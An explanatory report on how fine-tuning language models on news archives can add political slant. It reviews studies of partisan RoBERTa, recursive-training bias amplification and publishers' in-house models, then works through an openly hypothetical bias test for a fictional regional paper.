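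They located each model with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, both from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills blanks, so they followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "disagree". These are the average changes in RoBERTa's scores:

| Text used for further training | Social score | Economic score |
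|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Each scale is 20 points wide, so news moved the model by about 3% of the social scale and 4.5% of the economic one. Left-leaning Reddit text was the outlier, moving the social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Feng and colleagues describe most of the shifts as relatively small, and training on more text or making more passes over it did not push the model to the extremes. They also report critics' complaints that the questionnaire has vague statements and unclear scoring.

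Next they trained classifiers on the original RoBERTa and on four of the partisan versions, with the same labelled examples each time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so a classifier can't score well just by choosing the commoner label:

| Starting model | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.8% | 88.6% |
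| Right-leaning news | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3% | 86.0% |

Hate speech detection hardly changed overall, but the results varied by target group. The classifier built on left-leaning news scored higher than the one built on right-leaning news for hate speech against Black people (89.9 against 88.8) and Muslims (90.0 against 88.7), and lower for hate speech against Christians (87.8 against 89.6) and men (85.6 against 86.9). Misinformation classifiers were stricter about outlets with the opposite political leaning. For example, those built on left-leaning text were better at catching falsehoods from right-leaning media and worse at catching them from CNN or the New York Times.

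These gaps are mostly one or two points, and overall scores vary by up to 0.7 points between runs, so some of the differences between groups could be noise. The pattern across groups is more convincing than any single gap. It is much less clear what the pattern means for an individual politician. The study prints two examples, both labelled false in the test data, one quoting Donald Trump on crime and the other quoting Bernie Sanders on water bills in Flint. The classifiers built on left-leaning text marked the Trump example as false and the Sanders example as true, and those built on right-leaning text did the reverse. The name substitutions by Elbouanani and colleagues are better evidence that a classifier can react to a name, but the models they tested had not been trained on a particular outlet.

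### Generated text that becomes training data

If a newspaper publishes drafts written by its language model, those drafts enter its archive and become training data the next time it trains the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested an extreme version of this loop. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This model, "generation 0", produced 1,518 articles by continuing pieces of the originals. They trained generation 1 on only those generated articles and repeated the process up to generation 10. They labelled the output with a classifier that had an F1 score of 0.92 on real articles.

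| Text | Share labelled right-leaning |
|---|---|
| The real articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with 10% real articles kept in each round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier training text kept | 42.7% |

Even after training on balanced articles, generation 0 leaned further right than the original GPT-2. Keeping some real articles in each later round helped, but only because those articles were balanced. When the researchers started from centrist articles alone, the centrist share grew from 72.9% to 88.2% even with 10% of the real text kept in each round. A newspaper that mixes its own old articles back in would have much the same problem, because those articles have the newspaper's slant.

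Some of the drift probably comes from the experiment's design. The researchers generated the articles at temperature 0, which exaggerates a small lean. The 66 models come from six set-ups with 11 generations each, so each set-up ran only once. By generation 10, the text was largely incoherent, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably.

The study follows one article about a named person through the generations, an NBC piece on why Trump would struggle to soften his immigration policy. The generation 0 version has "illegal" immigrants in place of "undocumented" ones, and the generation 4 version describes Trump as "a man of action". The researchers picked this article as an illustration, so it can't show how often portrayals of people change like this.

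The drift is not always rightward. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) ran similar chains on political tweets with newer small models. The chains' final leaning depended on the leaning of the human tweets and, to a lesser extent, on the model, with Falcon3-1B ending somewhat further left than the others. The share of politically neutral tweets also rose, so a loop can make text blander as well as more partisan. A separate group, Wang et al. (2026), simulated loops in which users' preferences affect the next round of training data, and one of their two measures of bias rose while the other fell.

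A real newsroom is a much milder case because people still write and edit most of the articles. The simplest protection is to tag generated text on the day it appears so it can be left out of the next training run.

### Which publishers have trained their own models

The BBC is the clearest case of a publisher tuning a model on its own material. In April 2024, its head of AI research, Danijela Horak, told Fortune (2024) that her team had long been fine-tuning an open-source model on proprietary data. In March 2025, Archer described the next stage as the BBC's own language model, which would reflect its style and standards. That June, the BBC announced a public trial of Style Assist, which uses a BBC-trained model to rewrite reports from the Local Democracy Reporting Service in house style, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025).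 The service's reporters cover councils and work for local news companies. In July 2026, The Media Online (2026) listed Style Assist among the BBC's main AI tools. Rewriting a story by hand can take about 30 minutes. A journalist must approve each AI-assisted story before publication.

Nikkei, the Japanese business publisher, went further and trained a model from scratch. In a Japanese paper on a specialised model to help summarise news, Ishihara, Murata and colleagues (2025) describe training T5, a model design from Google, on 3.37 GB of Nikkei articles, then tuning it on pairs of articles and three-line summaries. It scored 0.472 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 0.424 for a general Japanese T5. According to a footnote, editors use a different system. Because the Nikkei model has no base model, researchers can't measure a shift in the way the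 earlier sections describe. They would have to compare it with a general Japanese model instead.

Nikkei's chatbot for subscribers instead uses Nikkei's own model to find relevant articles and an outside language model to write the answer from them, according to its engineering manager, Yosuke Suzuki, in the Reuters Institute's *What Nikkei learnt from building its own Japanese AI chatbot*. If the search finds no related article, the chatbot gives no answer. Any slant would come from the retrieved articles and the outside model. The company also keeps interviews out of the search because it may share the copyright with the interviewee, so the chatbot can't draw on the articles in which people speak for themselves at greatest length.

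Newsroom tools can draw on a publisher's material without any such training. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the newspaper has combined archive search, stylebook checks and document analysis in a tool called News Agent. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, has a model that applies its style guide on points such as percentage symbols and when to spell out numbers, according to *How DMG Media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (WAN-IFRA, 2026). An executive there describes training the model with the guidelines, but this may only mean putting them in the prompt.

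The Nikkei paper measured word overlap and invented content, and the accounts of the BBC's model are about style and speed, so none of this is evidence of slant.

### What slanted text does to readers

Readers who recognise a slant, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues, have not necessarily changed their minds, and testing whether they have requires a randomised experiment. Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers*, describe a pilot about the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rise of March 2023. The researchers collected facts, quotes and opinions from real coverage and used GPT to write several versions of the story. They varied the selection of facts, supplying 16 positive or 16 negative ones, for example, and varied the framing by changing the quotes, opinions and tone. They dropped two of the nine combinations of selection and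 framing as unrealistic, then gave each participant one of the remaining versions and asked questions about it.

Reading a slightly slanted article once could significantly change people's perceptions of the topic, and negative slants had more effect than positive ones. The account gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the change was large enough to matter. The articles were about interest rates, on which many people have no firm view, and opinions of a well-known politician may be harder to change. The slant also came from explicit instructions, so it was probably stronger and more consistent than one a model learns from an archive.

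Researchers could test an outlet model directly by showing one group of readers the model's summary of a story about Doe and another group the base model's summary, then asking both groups to rate her from 0 to 100. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,100 readers per group.

### When an outlet wants its own voice

A newspaper may reasonably want its tool to sound like the newspaper. The BBC trained Style Assist for that purpose. An openly conservative weekly does nothing wrong if a model helps it draft conservative editorials, because its readers know its slant. Removing every trace of the outlet from the model would also make the tool useless for house style.

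A learned slant misleads readers when they attribute a judgement to the wrong person or don't recognise it as a judgement. Bullet points above a news story look like a neutral summary, so an adjective that isn't in the story is misleading there, even if the paper's columnists use it every week. Similarly, if a tool restyling a partner's copy changed "the councillor" to "the controversial councillor", the word would appear in the work of a reporter at another company who never wrote it. And if the model learned "reckless" from quotations of Doe's opponents, the word was never the newspaper's own description.

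Archer says the BBC labels AI use wherever there is any risk that audiences might be materially misled. The same standard works for the voice a model learns from a news outlet. Its sentence length, spelling and treatment of numbers are unlikely to mislead readers, but an unattributed judgement of a person in a news summary could.

### A release check for one tool

Suppose a regional paper called the *Harbour Gazette* has fine-tuned an open model on its archive to summarise council reports. Jane Doe is the mayor and Ann Roe leads the opposition. Before using the tool, the paper wants to know whether the summaries add criticism of either woman that the reports don't contain.

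The editors take 400 reports that were not in the training data. In each one, they replace the central politician's name with a placeholder and remove her office, party and anything else that would identify her. A script then makes one copy with Doe's name and one with Roe's. Both are women, so the pronouns can stay. The tool and a comparison model each summarise all 800 copies. The comparison model is the same base model with the same training in summarising, but it was not trained on the archive.

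Two checkers read every summary beside its report, with the names hidden. They mark each unfavourable description of the politician that the report doesn't support. "Voted against the budget for the third time" doesn't support "obstructive". Here are the invented results:

| Model | Doe: summaries with an unsupported criticism | Roe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 0.5 points |
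| The *Gazette*'s tool | 40 of 400 (10.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 6.0 points |

The archive has added 5.5 points to the gap. Each report appears under both names, so the standard error depends on the reports where only one version drew a criticism. Say that the tool criticised only Doe in 34 reports and only Roe in 10. The standard error of its gap is then

√(34 + 10 − (34 − 10)² / 400) / 400 = 0.016, or 1.6 points

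If the comparison model's split is nine and seven, its standard error is 1.0 point. If the two models' errors are independent, the added gap of 5.5 points has a standard error of about 1.9 and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9 points. Repeated training runs matter for a claim about the newspaper, but they aren't needed here because the paper is releasing this particular model.

The newspaper should set its threshold before anyone sees the results. One workable rule is to require the whole 95% interval to lie between −5 and 5 points. With 400 reports, this tool fails that test, while a tool no more slanted than the comparison model would pass about 88% of the time. Five points is still a generous limit, because if the *Gazette* publishes 1,000 summaries a year about Doe, it allows up to 50 extra unearned criticisms. A limit of two points would need about 2,500 reports for the same chance of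 passing.

A name swap can't detect every slant. If the tool is biased against a policy, both women's summaries are affected equally and the gap stays at zero, so the editors should also compare the tool's overall rate with the comparison model's. They should repeat the count for unearned praise and, where a report includes the politician's reply, check whether the summary keeps it as often for Doe as for Roe.

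At $50 an hour, the test costs about $3,700, based on 20 hours to prepare the reports and a total of 53 hours for two people to each spend a minute on each of 1,600 summaries. The remedies vary more in price. *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports training GPT-2 on Nikkei articles in 45 hours on one rented eight-GPU machine. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost $720, which is a useful upper figure for computing.

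| Remedy | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing rule | 40 hours to build, 8 hours a year to review flagged summaries | $2,400 |
| Edited training data | 17 hours of checking, retraining, a new test | $5,200 |
| Mixed sources | $10,000 licence for other outlets' articles, retraining, a new test | $14,400 |
| Disclosure | 4 hours to write and approve a notice | $200 |

Under a sourcing rule, software compares each summary with its report and removes any description of a named person that isn't in the report or has lost its attribution. It can't restore a reply that the summary left out. The editors can test the rule on the summaries they have already labelled, provided nobody adjusted it to fit them. If it removes four in five of the unsupported criticisms, Doe's count falls from 40 to 8 and Roe's from 16 to 3. The added gap then drops to 0.75 points, with an interval of about −2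 to 3, and the tool passes.

**Editing the training data** is worth the money if the criticisms have an identifiable source. The editors might find that most of the words used about Doe come from two columnists. They could then remove opinion pieces from the collection and train the model again. Rewriting only the sentences about Doe would improve the test result, but the tool would describe the next mayor with the same slant.

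**Mixed sources.** Adding articles from other outlets dilutes the house style along with the slant, and it helps only if those outlets have a different slant. Feng and colleagues tried a related idea with classifiers, combining models trained on sources from different political sides. The combination reached 90.9% balanced accuracy on misinformation, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan model. However, combining models often helps whatever their politics, and each extra model adds to the running cost.

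**Disclosure.** BBC guidance quoted by the trade site IBC suggests telling audiences that AI was used, how, and why. Nikkei Asia's *Automatically generated content policy* warns that automatic translations don't go through editorial review. The *Gazette* could write that a model trained on its archive drafted the summary and an editor checked it. The notice would be honest, but it would not reduce the 5.5-point slant, and readers could not tell from it that Doe gets harsher adjectives than Roe.

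The *Gazette* should therefore add the sourcing rule and the notice now, and remove the columns when it next retrains the model. After retraining, it will need 400 new reports, because the old ones may be in the archive by then.
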